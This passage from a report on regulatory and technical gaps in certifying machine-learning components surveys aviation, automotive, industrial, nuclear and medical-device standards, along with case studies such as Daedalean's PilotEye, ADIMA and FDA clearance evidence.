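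EASA (2026) released Issue 03 of its concept paper as a proposal in June and accepted comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules and facts) and Level 3 applications, and it is the last concept paper in the agency's current plan. In September, EASA still called it a "proposed" issue. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows this phase of guidance and rulemaking running until 2027.

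### The unfinished industry standard

EASA and the FAA expect a joint standard to supply much of the missing detail. EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and the American standards body SAE International calls it ARP6983. A committee has been working on it since 2019. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a vote on an earlier draft drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee at the time aimed to publish in June 2026. That month, EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development. Zietsman gives December 2026 as the new target.

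The first edition will cover only supervised models that don't change in service, up to integrity level C. The committee left out information security and human factors. EUROCAE planned separate reports on them, followed by an analysis of the gaps for reinforcement learning in June 2027. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that the committee has not agreed on even initial guidance for levels A and B. The committee's members come from companies, universities and the authorities, so the disagreement is some evidence that the obstacle is technical. It could also reflect caution about writing the first rules for catastrophic functions before there is experience with minor ones.

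The committee's draft and EASA's guide differ slightly in which software levels they cover. Europe grades air traffic management software from level 1, the strictest, to level 4. The draft covers learned components at levels 2 to 4, but Issue 02 of EASA's guide initially excludes levels 1 and 2. A supplier could therefore follow the draft correctly at level 2 and still have a product that EASA wasn't ready to accept.

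Once published, the standard will give applicants an agreed set of steps, but each authority must still recognise it as a means of compliance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's main concern was whether the standard would be ready in time for the agency's rulemaking. The FAA has a more basic objection.

### The American approach

The FAA has no equivalent of EASA's long list of objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, call its strategy "applications-first". An applicant proposes a product, and for each new question it raises, the applicant and the agency agree on a method and record it in an issue paper. The agency prefers to start with fixed models in minor functions and to write broader guidance after it has some experience.

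Its objection to ED-324 is that the committee concentrates on how developers build a model and pays too little attention to the finished product. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that it wants applicants to turn into requirements and then demonstrate:

- precision, or how closely the outputs match the expected ones in the data
- behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain
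- the expected error when the model makes predictions
- the level of statistical confidence in the output
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

EASA requires most of these measurements too, so the approaches differ mainly in emphasis. Measuring the finished model is more direct, but testing has limits when the permitted failure rate is very low. Evidence about the development process is easier to collect, but nobody has shown how much each step reduces the failure rate.

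The FAA's method makes it harder to tell from documents which requirements are still open, because the answers may be in agreements about single projects. For example, Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, the training data and the test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper that sets out a means of compliance for it at level D. The agency's general policy contains no such means of compliance.

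Collins also chose an easy case. The network replaces a slower conventional calculation, which engineers can presumably run to find the right answer for any test input. The agreement shows that the FAA has an accepted method for at least one neural network, but developers of vision systems can copy little from it because they have no such calculation to check a runway camera's output against.

Bezzecchi and colleagues want both authorities to endorse one standard and to recognise each other's findings. Their employers would save money, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. A company that must prepare two sets of evidence for the same aircraft may decide that a small improvement isn't worth the cost, even if it could satisfy either authority alone.

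### Road vehicles

The main safety standards for cars divide hazards by cause. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken sensor or a defective chip. For the strictest integrity level, the usual target is fewer than one dangerous failure from random hardware faults in 100 million hours. To check this, engineers use an industry-accepted method in which they list how each part can fail, look up or estimate the failure rates, and combine them.

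ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers cases in which a system works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation, such as when a camera with no fault mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow. Makers must look for both known and unknown dangerous scenarios. They can test the known ones on a track or in a simulator. To find unknown ones, they can drive until surprises become rare, but the industry has no agreed rule for when to stop. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles without a death shows how long a purely statistical answer could take.

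ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, connects these standards to machine learning. Makers using it derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage data throughout its life cycle, and build an argument that the result is safe enough. It doesn't set a single acceptable error rate for pedestrian detectors. One rate wouldn't suit every use, since a detector in a slow delivery robot needs less range than one in a car on a motorway. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, also requires a safety case and lists what it should cover, but leaves the developer to justify the methods and limits. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the aviation committee drew on UL 4600.

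These omissions do not always keep a product off the market. US car makers certify their own vehicles, so they don't need a federal agency to accept a method before they sell a car. When a standard leaves a requirement open, the car maker often decides what is enough, and a court may review that decision only after an accident.

### Machinery and process control

Many machine builders and chemical plants base their safety systems on IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety functions. Take a valve that must close if the pressure in a tank gets too high. For a simple valve that staff test regularly, engineers can estimate the chance that it will fail when needed:

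chance of failure ≈ dangerous failure rate × time between tests / 2

If hidden faults appear once in a million hours and staff test the valve once a year, the valve will fail about 4 times in 1,000 demands. That rate is in the range for level 2 on the standard's four-level scale, where level 4 is the strictest. Engineers have used this method for decades.

The formula doesn't work for a learned model that decides when to close the valve. The formula assumes that faults appear at random over time and that a test finds them, so that repair makes the equipment as good as new. A fixed model doesn't wear out, but if it gives a wrong answer to one combination of pressures, it will give the same wrong answer next year, even if it passes an annual test on other combinations. The engineer needs to know how often dangerous combinations occur and how many of them the model gets wrong, and the standard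 has no comparable formula for this.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can assure Class I technology with existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards aren't enough, but developers can identify the properties they need and use additional methods to achieve them. For Class III, nobody has identified a sufficient set of methods. Class III applies to a technology in a particular use, not to AI in general.

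The robot company and its assessor could easily disagree about the camera's class. If the assessor accepts statistical evidence like that of Thumm and colleagues, Class II is plausible. If not, the company might do better to keep a conventional scanner in charge of safety and use the camera only to reduce unnecessary stops. The technical report contains no binding requirements that would settle the disagreement. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the report's ideas into requirements an assessor can check, with guidance and worked examples.

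### Nuclear power

In 2024, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a regulatory gap assessment by the Southwest Research Institute. The institute looked for places where the agency's regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet its rules, might not fit AI. Some gaps arise because a guide assumes that a person will carry out an action. Others concern testing before start-up and periodic checks during operation.

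These are different kinds of problem, so the number of guides with gaps would be a poor measure of how many tests are missing. If a guide refers to an operator who reads a gauge, officials may only need to change the wording. New wording won't fix periodic checks, because the agency has no method for deciding how often to recheck a learned model or what drop in performance should take it out of service, nothing comparable to the established industry standard it recognises for independently verifying ordinary safety software.

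Regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain also published shared principles for AI in nuclear applications in 2024. These show applicants what the regulators care about, but a principle such as keeping people in control is not a means of compliance. Applicants still have to propose evidence and persuade the regulator that it is enough for their plant.

### Does the same gap exist in nine sectors?

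In the June 2026 paper on aviation's lessons for AI, Zietsman reports a gap shared by nine regulated sectors. It concerns the documents that instruct an AI system, such as a language model's standing prompt, rather than the tests of learned components that EASA and the car industry are working on. Zietsman argues that none of the sectors requires such a document to link its claims to evidence, state when it stops being valid, and define what would count as proof that the system complies.

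Zietsman bases this claim on a "structured regulatory corpus audit", which is hard to judge because the paper gives no search terms, selection rules or list of rejected documents. Most of the eight sectors other than aviation get one paragraph about one to three documents. One of them, management consulting, has no regulator of its own, so the lack of a rule there is unsurprising. The audit omits road vehicles, although UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 were obvious documents to check.

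Some of the examples are also out of date or from the wrong industry. For banks, Zietsman relies on SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve had replaced two months earlier. For insurance, the paper cites the British supervisory statement SS1/23, which the Bank of England's regulator wrote for banks. These mistakes make it more likely that the search would have missed a suitable rule, though they don't show that one exists.

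Instead of searching less rigorous sectors for the three requirements, Zietsman also infers that if aviation, the most rigorous sector, lacks them, their absence in the others "follows with certainty". That inference is valid only if every sector adopts the same requirements in the same order, with aviation always first. Two of the paper's own examples from outside aviation are evidence against this. Zietsman names the FDA's plans for future changes to medical software as the closest thing in any sector to an expiry condition for AI, and credits IEC 61508 with the most precise rules on when to revalidate a system.

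Such differences arise because regulators tend to write rules for the products that companies bring to them. EASA can postpone questions about models that change in service by refusing to approve them, but a medical regulator that receives applications for regularly updated software has to decide how to handle them. A sector with weaker rules overall may therefore have the best rule on a particular point.

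The paper's figures on actual practice don't make the inference sound. Zietsman reports scores for 34 instruction documents on seven principles, and 32 fell below the chosen threshold. None of the 34 stated when it should expire. AI models rated the documents using Zietsman's own scoring scheme, and Zietsman acknowledges the circularity. Nobody has yet compared the scores with failures in use, so it is not known whether a low score means a more dangerous system.

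Zietsman may still be right that none of the documents the paper names requires an expiry date for a system prompt. A regulator could close that gap by adding the requirement to its rules, without any new test method. Closing the gap in EASA's guidance for large networks at level A would require a new method, because current ones can't demonstrate the required failure rate.

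## Attempts to certify or assess real systems

Trying to certify or assess a real system is the most direct test of the claim that tools are missing, because the assessor must accept or reject particular evidence. An attempt may show that a seemingly impossible requirement is manageable, or that a requirement with dozens of published methods can still stop a project. However, few attempts are well documented, and in some of those the developers judged their own work.

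### Daedalean's traffic detector

Aviation's longest public attempt began in July 2019, when EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean started a ten-month study of neural networks in safety-critical aircraft functions. A second study ran from July 2020 to May 2021. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes both. The first study dealt with a network that guides landings by camera, and it produced EASA's W-shaped process. The second dealt with a network that spots other aircraft, and by the end of it the partners had examined every step of the process. The studies led to no approval, and they come with a disclaimer that readers should not expect any future certification because of them.

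Daedalean then tried to get PilotEye certified, a product that uses cameras to detect drones, gliders and aircraft without transponders, which a pilot's electronic traffic display can miss. According to Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes*, Daedalean's partner Avidyne, an avionics manufacturer, applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft type. EASA was to validate the result at the same time.

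Daedalean's roadmap shows an FAA issue paper and the equivalent EASA document in April 2022, certification at level C in 2023, and an upgrade to level B, for a system that lands the aircraft in an emergency, in 2024. The dates then slipped, and Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the company expected approval of the traffic detector by early 2025. Chief executive Bas Gouverneur told Scerri at the 2025 Paris Airshow that the company was aiming for the end of that year (*Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*, 2025).

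No certificate for PilotEye appears to be public. In January 2026, ASDNews' *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean* (2026) reported that Destinus, which makes flight technology for civil and military customers, had bought Daedalean. Destinus's founder mentioned interceptors, cruise missiles, drones and civil aviation in a statement on the sale, but not a certificate.

The companies have not explained the delay. Gouverneur called certification "the big unsolved debate in aviation" but said that Daedalean had developed a method with both authorities. If so, a recognised method existed, and the company may still have lacked evidence. It was still flying an aircraft and a helicopter over deserts, mountains and other terrain to gather data and test the system. But a chief executive with a product to sell would be unlikely to tell a trade magazine that an authority remained unconvinced.

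Gathering such evidence is expensive. In *Certifying the Future*, Evans (2025) reports on a panel where Jon Damush, now head of the avionics company uAvionix, described earlier work on a similar detector. The team flew more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train it. If a company flew another 17,000 for testing and the detector never missed, the result would support a claim that it misses fewer than one in about 5,700 encounters. A start-up may know which flights it needs but be unable to pay for them, which is an access gap.

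A company may find customers who don't require a certificate. Gouverneur called military markets without certification "excellent proving grounds". They may well be, but a company that can sell its product there has less reason to finish a civil certification.

### An altitude adviser at level D

A Collins Aerospace neural network that suggests a cruising altitude is the strongest candidate for the first approved machine-learning function in a cockpit. Kyle Ford of Collins told the same panel that the company had worked directly with the FAA for over a year. The function gave pilots nothing new because, Ford said, "the goal was to test the certification path itself".

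Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report an approved level D means of compliance that applies to several of the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment. They write that the project showed that new machine-learning algorithms can be certified under existing processes, but approving the product itself is a separate decision from approving the means of compliance.

A year of work is a lot for a function whose failure would be a minor problem. Much of that work was needed because this applicant was the first, and the next applicant with a similar function should need less.

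Others have argued that existing standards are sufficient at the lower levels. *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II*, a talk in NASA's archive, presents a method for developing a deep neural network that is meant to meet every objective of the current standards at levels D and C. At the time, there was no recognised means of compliance for machine learning even at those levels. If the speakers were right, applicants at those levels needed official acceptance of such a method rather than a new kind of test.

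### ADIMA and the question of how much data is enough

*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) gives a more detailed account of how a University of Stuttgart team applied EASA's guidance to its own system, ADIMA, which identifies devices plugged into an aircraft's computers. ADIMA passes a series of currents through a device, measures the voltages, and uses the resulting curve to identify the device as a red, yellow, green or blue LED or something else.

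The team considered using ADIMA in cabin lighting, where it needs only level D, and in emergency lighting, where it needs level A because the lights must not all fail together. The hazard analysis also showed that treating another device as an LED could start a fire.

ADIMA uses two small networks: a classifier that identifies an LED's colour and an autoencoder that acts as a monitor. The autoencoder compresses each curve to two numbers and then tries to rebuild it. It was trained on curves from working LEDs, so a badly rebuilt curve is a sign of an unfamiliar device. The team measured 20 LEDs of each colour 20 times, which gave 1,600 curves for training and validation.

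The tests produced mixed results:

- The classifier was right on every training and validation curve.
- It was wrong about every motor and every empty socket, because it can only answer with a colour. It was usually almost certain of its wrong answers. The autoencoder caught these cases.
- On LEDs that the team had artificially aged, the classifier named the right colour 83.3% of the time.
- The autoencoder judged 14% of new LEDs to be aged and 16.5% of aged LEDs to be new.
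- A different type of green LED had got into the temperature tests. Its curve resembled that of a blue LED, so the classifier got it wrong and the autoencoder noticed nothing.

A monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs can miss a misleading input that looks familiar, such as the green LED, which nobody had planned to test for.

The requirements set limits of 5% and 1% for the two kinds of error in judging an LED's health. The autoencoder's error rates were much higher, but the team itself judged them acceptable because an aged LED still gives light and a new one may have a manufacturing flaw. That argument is reasonable if "aged" doesn't mean "unhealthy", but an outside assessor would have wanted that settled before the test.

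The university couldn't provide the independent reviewers that EASA requires at the higher levels. Three people divided up the data collection, but the person who collected the main test data also did the analysis and the implementation.

The team didn't cover 13 of the objectives in EASA's guidance. Seven don't apply at level D, and most of the rest concern plans and procedures that the project had no reason to write. EASA's objectives on explanations, human factors and ethics didn't fit a system that pilots never see. The team classed ADIMA as Level 3, full automation, which the guidance didn't yet cover.

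Luettig and colleagues struggled to confirm that the operational design domain and the data were appropriate. They could show they had kept the test data separate from training, but they had no reliable way to decide "how much is enough". The four colours differ in only one feature of the curve, so ADIMA's task is far simpler than recognising a person. The makers of the robot camera should therefore expect to struggle with the same question.

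Part of the difficulty was that the project was small, whereas a manufacturer could test thousands of LEDs. Measuring the same LED 20 times reveals little about other LEDs. Even if the 20 LEDs of one colour had been an untouched test set and ADIMA had identified all of them, that would show only that it fails on fewer than about one such LED in seven.

The team also tried the Overarching Properties, a method that a working group developed with NASA and the FAA. An applicant argues that the intended behaviour is the right one, that the system carries it out, and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm, rather than meeting a fixed list of objectives. The team then looked for defeaters, which are reasons why such an argument might fail. It couldn't show that its list of operating conditions was complete, it had no measure of how much testing was enough, and it couldn't be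 sure it had found every source of unintended behaviour. In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues apply the same method to an example system that aligns an aircraft with a runway.

Two such different methods led to the same obstacle, so EASA's wording is probably not the cause. EASA had anticipated the problem. Its research project MLEAP was meant to find, in EASA's words, "concrete means of compliance" for three topics: whether data are complete and representative, how well a model generalises, and how robust it is. Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis spent two years on the work. *MLEAP Final Report* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024) summarised the results in May 2024, six months before the ADIMA paper came out. According to a notice in the full report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval*, it expresses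 the contractors' opinion. An applicant can borrow a method from it but can't assume that EASA will accept the result.

Aviation authorities also sometimes define by agreement how much testing is enough. Luettig and colleagues cite the European rules for equipment used to land in poor visibility. Under one option, an applicant passes after at least 46 successful approaches. Regulators accepted 90% confidence because flying many more approaches would be impractical. By the formula for trials without a failure, 46 successes support a success rate of about 95%. That rate is far too low for most safety functions, but authorities could agree on a required number of tests for learned components at level D in the same way.

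### Building a safety case in stages

Some teams organise their evidence as a safety case instead of working through an authority's checklist. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York, is a widely known six-stage method for doing this with learned components.

| Stage | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Safety scoping | Describes the system and its surroundings, and gives the learned component its share of the safety requirements |
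| Safety requirements | Translates these into terms a developer can use, such as how many people a detector may miss |
| Data management | Specifies the data, justifies the specification and collects the data |
| Model learning | Trains the model, tests it internally and keeps a log |
| Model verification | Checks the model against the requirements |
| Model deployment | Tests the model inside the whole system and records its errors |

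At each stage, the team fills in a standard argument pattern with its own evidence. If verification fails, the team goes back to an earlier stage, for example to collect better data. AMLAS assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct, which the overall safety case must prove.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends the original method, which is for supervised learning, to models that learn by trial and error. Its example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid one obstacle, and spend little time in eight danger zones.

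In the first stage, the team runs a structured review of what could go wrong. It finds that about 20 time steps in danger zones could put the cargo at substantial risk, and that a collision could endanger the people who recover the vehicle. The team turns these hazards into three requirements. The vehicle must reach its goal on at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 steps in danger zones. The third requirement rules out a collision "on any mission with probability of 0.1", which presumably means that the vehicle may hit the obstacle on at most one mission in ten, though an assessor would need to confirm this.

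In the second stage, engineers would normally translate these requirements for the developers, but this is unnecessary here because the vehicle's model controls every movement. No single movement is safe or unsafe by itself, so the team has to judge whole sequences. The team also warns the developers that two of the requirements conflict with the goal of arriving quickly, since the shortest route may go through a danger zone.

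The third stage changes most, because there is no collection of labelled examples to inspect. The team writes a training plan and an internal test plan, and an independent team writes the verification plan. Imrie and colleagues apply AMLAS's usual data standards to the simulator, which must reproduce the real physics, cover the whole operating environment and give the model the same kind of sensor readings it will get in use. The training plan must also ensure that the model explores unusual situations often enough.

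The resulting evidence is only as reliable as the simulator. In this example, just 29 missions without a collision are enough to show a collision rate below one in ten, but it would take experiments with a physical vehicle to show that simulated collisions predict real ones. Under AMLAS-RL, a team must justify its simulator, but the method can't provide the evidence for that justification.

SMIRK, an experimental pedestrian emergency-braking system from Sweden, comes closer to a real product. Its developers followed every stage of AMLAS and published the complete safety case and the software. The hazards include braking when nobody is there, which could cause a rear-end collision. The developers used the hazards to set limits on missed pedestrians and false alarms at various distances. They then trained a detector, added an autoencoder to reject unfamiliar images, and tested the system. They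 did all of this in a simulator, with a deliberately simple operational design domain. SMIRK shows that a small team can produce the full safety argument that AMLAS requires, but it provides no evidence about real roads.

### Three European assessment schemes

Testing organisations have also developed schemes that cover many kinds of AI. The one used most in practice is an audit catalogue that TÜV Austria, an inspection and certification company, has been developing with Johannes Kepler University Linz since 2019. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) reports that TÜV Austria's auditors have used the catalogue on several systems already in operation.

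The core of an audit is a statistical test. The applicant first defines the application domain as a statistical distribution, covering which situations can occur and how often. It then sets minimum performance requirements based on the risk. Finally, someone draws new samples from that domain, independently of the development data, and tests whether the system meets the requirements.

For the robot camera, the company would have to state, for example, that workers kneel in 10% of approaches. It would then sample approaches at random from working factories instead of staging them. This gives the test the same mix of situations as real use, but makes it expensive.

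The auditors encountered several common mistakes:

- Data leakage, where information from the test data gets into training. If pictures of the same worker appear in both, the camera may seem to recognise people in general when it has learned to recognise that worker.
- Inadequate domain definitions. If the company writes only "a factory floor", nobody can tell whether a sample represents it.
- Neglect of biases in the data.
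- No controls for drift, a change in conditions after deployment, such as new uniforms.

None of these mistakes is due to a missing test. Developers have known for decades how to keep training and test data apart, so a company that fails an audit because of leakage needs more careful staff. TÜV Austria has a commercial interest in the catalogue, since it sells these audits and helped found a company to offer them more widely. The university partners have an academic interest in it.

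In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues, a Swiss group, developed a certification scheme with the certifier CertX. They analysed 38 laws, standards and guidance documents, including EASA's, and identified 95 technical methods for assessing models. The scheme breaks trustworthiness into objectives and lists means of compliance for each.

| Aspect | Objectives | Means of compliance |
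|---|---|---|
| General | 5 | 14 |
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Reliability | 36 | 105 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 17 |

Only two of the 139 objectives concern safety, though some of the reliability objectives would also help a machine builder, and the group was still adding to the scheme. Even so, the objectives as a whole reflect the general concerns of AI ethics and the AI Act more than those of a factory inspector.

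Many means of compliance also leave the hardest decision to the applicant. To meet one objective, for example, the applicant must choose suitable performance metrics, state the performance it expects and justify the choice. The robot company could do all this properly and still have no limit that its assessor accepts.

Forster and colleagues tested methods and metrics on real cases, but they acknowledge that the explanation and robustness toolboxes that implement them were developed largely without regard to regulation. It is therefore "not entirely clear" whether the toolboxes are suitable for assessing compliance, so a certifier with 95 methods to choose from may not know which results to trust.

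The French project PRISSMA studied the safety of automated road transport from April 2021 to April 2024. One of its reports, *WP6 State of the Art Risk Assessment and Certification for AI* by Hussain, Caritey and Barbosa, reviews how other industries judge risk. In French railway practice, the maker of a system that isn't innovative can start from an existing reference system and analyse only the differences, while an innovative system needs a complete safety study. A maker that replaces conventional software with a learned component is likely to lose this shortcut, even if the component does the same job. It may then need more evidence than its competitors, even if there is no new gap in test methods.

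The review also maps labels and certificates for AI, using LNE's certification standard for AI processes as its worked example. That standard covers how an organisation develops AI and does not establish how safely a particular vehicle drives. The three reviewers work at Airbus Protect and LNE, which were also two of the three members of the MLEAP consortium. A few organisations seem to hold much of Europe's practical knowledge about assessing AI, which makes the shortage of assessors harder to fix quickly.

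### When the model belongs to someone else

The developers of all the systems described so far could inspect their own training data, but a factory or hospital that buys a general-purpose model usually can't inspect the data used to train it. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot (2025) explored how such organisations can test their systems without that access. It matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI, including banks and a hospital, with 16 specialist testing firms.

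The pairs tested complete applications, not just the underlying models. The organisers' main lessons were that teams had to work out which failures mattered in their own setting, that ready-made test data seldom fitted, and that checking intermediate steps often revealed more than checking the final answer. Many testers used another language model to grade answers, which the organisers recommended doing only with care and human checks. The pilot showed that outside testers can produce useful evidence without access to the developer's confidential information. It issued no certificates and set no pass marks, so it does not establish what a safety regulator would accept.

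Assessors can't answer some questions without inside access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, examine how independent auditors could assess the companies that build the most capable models. They find that most outside assessments rely on public information and products anyone can use. When a developer grants more access, it is usually under a private contract, and the developer can influence the assessment's timing, its scope and whether the results are published. Readers of a favourable assessment may not know whether the developer softened or withheld other findings.

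Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit gives and are distinct from integrity levels. Current practice reaches the first level at best, where auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can mainly assess a particular system. At the second, they see more non-public information, take less on trust and look at the whole company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels aren't feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons.

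This field has both an existence gap and an access gap. Developers could make the second level much more common now by opening their records to auditors, but the upper levels also need research. Several contributors work for organisations that assess models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for audits. But the restrictions they describe are much the same as those that auditors reported to Ojewale and colleagues.

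An audit of this kind would cover misuse by criminals, theft of the model, social effects and unintended behaviour in general, but it wouldn't certify a hospital's use of the model. The hospital needs to know how often the model omits a drug allergy when it summarises the hospital's own patient notes. Even an auditor with complete access to the developer could not measure that without the hospital's records and procedures.

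The hospital can measure the omissions itself, but it can't inspect the training data to rule out data leakage, where the model has already seen the test cases in training. One solution is to test on patient records written after the developer finished training the model. A factory could do the same with new inspection pictures. The test might then support a claim of a modest failure rate, perhaps enough for a tool whose output a nurse checks every time.

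Updates are harder to deal with. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change their models and the software around them. They want audits to state the conditions under which the findings hold and to lapse when those conditions change. The hospital's own test results could become misleading for the same reason. Before relying on them, the hospital should get a contract that fixes the model version, requires notice of changes and leaves time to repeat the test. If the supplier refuses, the hospital could run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. That would fix the version, although the training data would probably remain unknown.

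Even with such a contract, the model would not be suitable for a machine's protective function, because the factory could give an assessor almost no evidence about the model's data and training.

### Which attempts become public

The published cases are unrepresentative because researchers and companies mostly choose functions whose failure would have mild consequences. Luettig and colleagues reviewed 70 articles on AI in aerospace from 2014 to 2024 and classed only three of the applications as hazardous. Collins deliberately picked a low-criticality function for its trial. Such choices are sensible for a first attempt, but they make success more likely.

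Companies that volunteer are also unusual. Daedalean helped develop the process it later had to follow, so it knew much more about what EASA expected than an ordinary applicant would. Public showcases are selective too. Ryan reports that EASA picked ten finalists from 50 entries for a competition at its AI conference in September 2026. They included an aid that helps crews compare options but leaves the decision to the pilot, a system for analysing safety reports and a tool that helps engineers with certification paperwork. Their selection doesn't show that any of them could pass an assessment as a safety function.

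Companies rarely announce that they were refused certification or withdrew an application. The only visible sign of trouble with PilotEye was that its target dates kept moving. Outsiders would probably see much the same thing whether an authority had rejected the evidence or the company had run short of money. A list of public successes therefore makes certification look easier than it is.

University projects, by contrast, can make certification look harder than it is. The ADIMA team had 80 LEDs, no independent reviewers and no product to sell, and an unsolved problem is an acceptable result for a research paper. The team's failure to cover an objective is weak evidence that a large manufacturer would fail too.

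## Records of medical devices and driverless cars already in use

Few companies have published an account of trying to certify a learned component, but regulators have let more than 1,600 AI-enabled medical devices onto the US market, and driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. These products are the strongest evidence against the claim that the tools for certification are missing, because it is hard to see how so many came into use if nobody could assess them.

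That argument tends to treat authorisation, adequate testing and safety in use as the same thing. An authority can authorise a product on modest evidence if the law allows it. Tests are adequate only if they would have exposed a dangerous product. A product has proved safe only when many people have used it and somebody has counted the harm. Doctors may catch a poorly tested device's mistakes before they do any damage, while a well-tested device may injure people in a hospital that uses it for a different purpose.

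### How a medical device gets cleared

Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 devices on the FDA's list in September 2026. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them, and many of these check medical images for findings such as bleeding in the brain. The count is approximate because the FDA identifies devices mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and misses some, according to the page that introduces the list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*.

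| Route to market | Devices | When it applies | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 1,553 | A similar device is already legally on sale | The new device is as safe and effective as the earlier one |
| De Novo | 40 | The device is new in kind, with low to moderate risk | The device is safe and effective in its own right |
| Premarket approval | 21 | The device is high-risk | Clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness |

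Only 1.3% of the devices went through the FDA's strictest review. Many of the others would count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but the FDA treats them as moderate-risk, usually because a doctor also looks at the scan. So the list is weaker evidence about dangerous functions than its length suggests.

Under the 510(k) route, named after a section of US law, the maker chooses an earlier device, called the predicate, and shows that the new one has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must also show that the differences raise no new kind of safety question and that the new device performs about as well. Makers of image software usually do this by running it on stored scans that experts have labelled, then reporting how many findings it catches and how often it raises a false alarm. The route doesn't require prospective human testing, in which researchers follow patients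 from the start of a study (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*).

Comparison with a predicate gives the maker a threshold to meet, and the lack of one has been a problem in almost every other industry. Small companies can evidently manage the comparison, since AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 502 of the 740 companies on the FDA's list of AI devices at the end of 2025 had only one device there.

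Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) report in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that many predicates, the earlier devices against which new ones are compared, never had rigorous clinical validation. A new device can therefore inherit gaps in its predicate's evidence. Small losses in performance can also add up. Suppose a detector catches 90% of findings and each successor catches two percentage points fewer than the device before it. The fifth successor catches 80%, although no reviewer saw a difference larger than two points.

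#### Approving changes in advance

A retrained model would normally need a new application. Since December 2022, US law has let a maker ask the FDA to approve later changes along with the original device. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test each one, and how they could affect the device's benefits and risks. Changes that follow the plan need no new application. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Ultrasound*, a review from August 2026, lists these plans among the FDA's recommendations for managing AI devices throughout their life.

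For example, a company might sell software that finds lung nodules on scans from two makes of scanner. Its plan could allow it to add a third make if the retrained model still catches at least 90% of nodules on 500 new scans. If the model catches 88%, the company can't release it under the plan. The company must commit to a test before it knows the result, so it can't choose a flattering measure afterwards. But if it retrains the model after a failure, it may need new scans, just as EASA's applicants may need a new test set.

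EASA does not accept models that keep learning in service. The FDA's change control plans mostly do not cover such learning either, but they give manufacturers an accepted way to replace one fixed model with another, which aviation could adopt.

### The evidence behind the clearances

In August 2024, researchers at the University of North Carolina reported in *Nature Medicine* that 226 of the 521 AI devices the FDA had authorised between 1995 and 2022, or more than 40%, lacked clinical validation data. People still quote the figure, though the FDA's list of authorised AI devices has since tripled.

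A larger review, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), found much the same in the public documents for 903 devices. The documents reported a clinical study for 505 devices, stated that there had been none for 218, and left it unclear for the other 180. Fewer than a third of the clinical evaluations gave separate results for men and women, so a hospital often can't check whether a device was tested on patients like its own.

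Abulibdeh and colleagues examined how many devices had been tested for their effect on patients, such as whether they reduced deaths or strokes. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised by 5 December 2025 to a registered trial. The main result measured was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure in 28 of those trials, workflow in three, and benefit to patients in three.

The figure of three is probably too low. The researchers found trials through registration numbers in the FDA's public summaries, and the FDA warns that these summaries leave out most of what an application may contain. If a maker ran a trial but didn't cite its number there, the researchers would have missed it unless their separate search of medical journals found it. Abulibdeh and colleagues concede that missing publications don't prove that the FDA's oversight was deficient.

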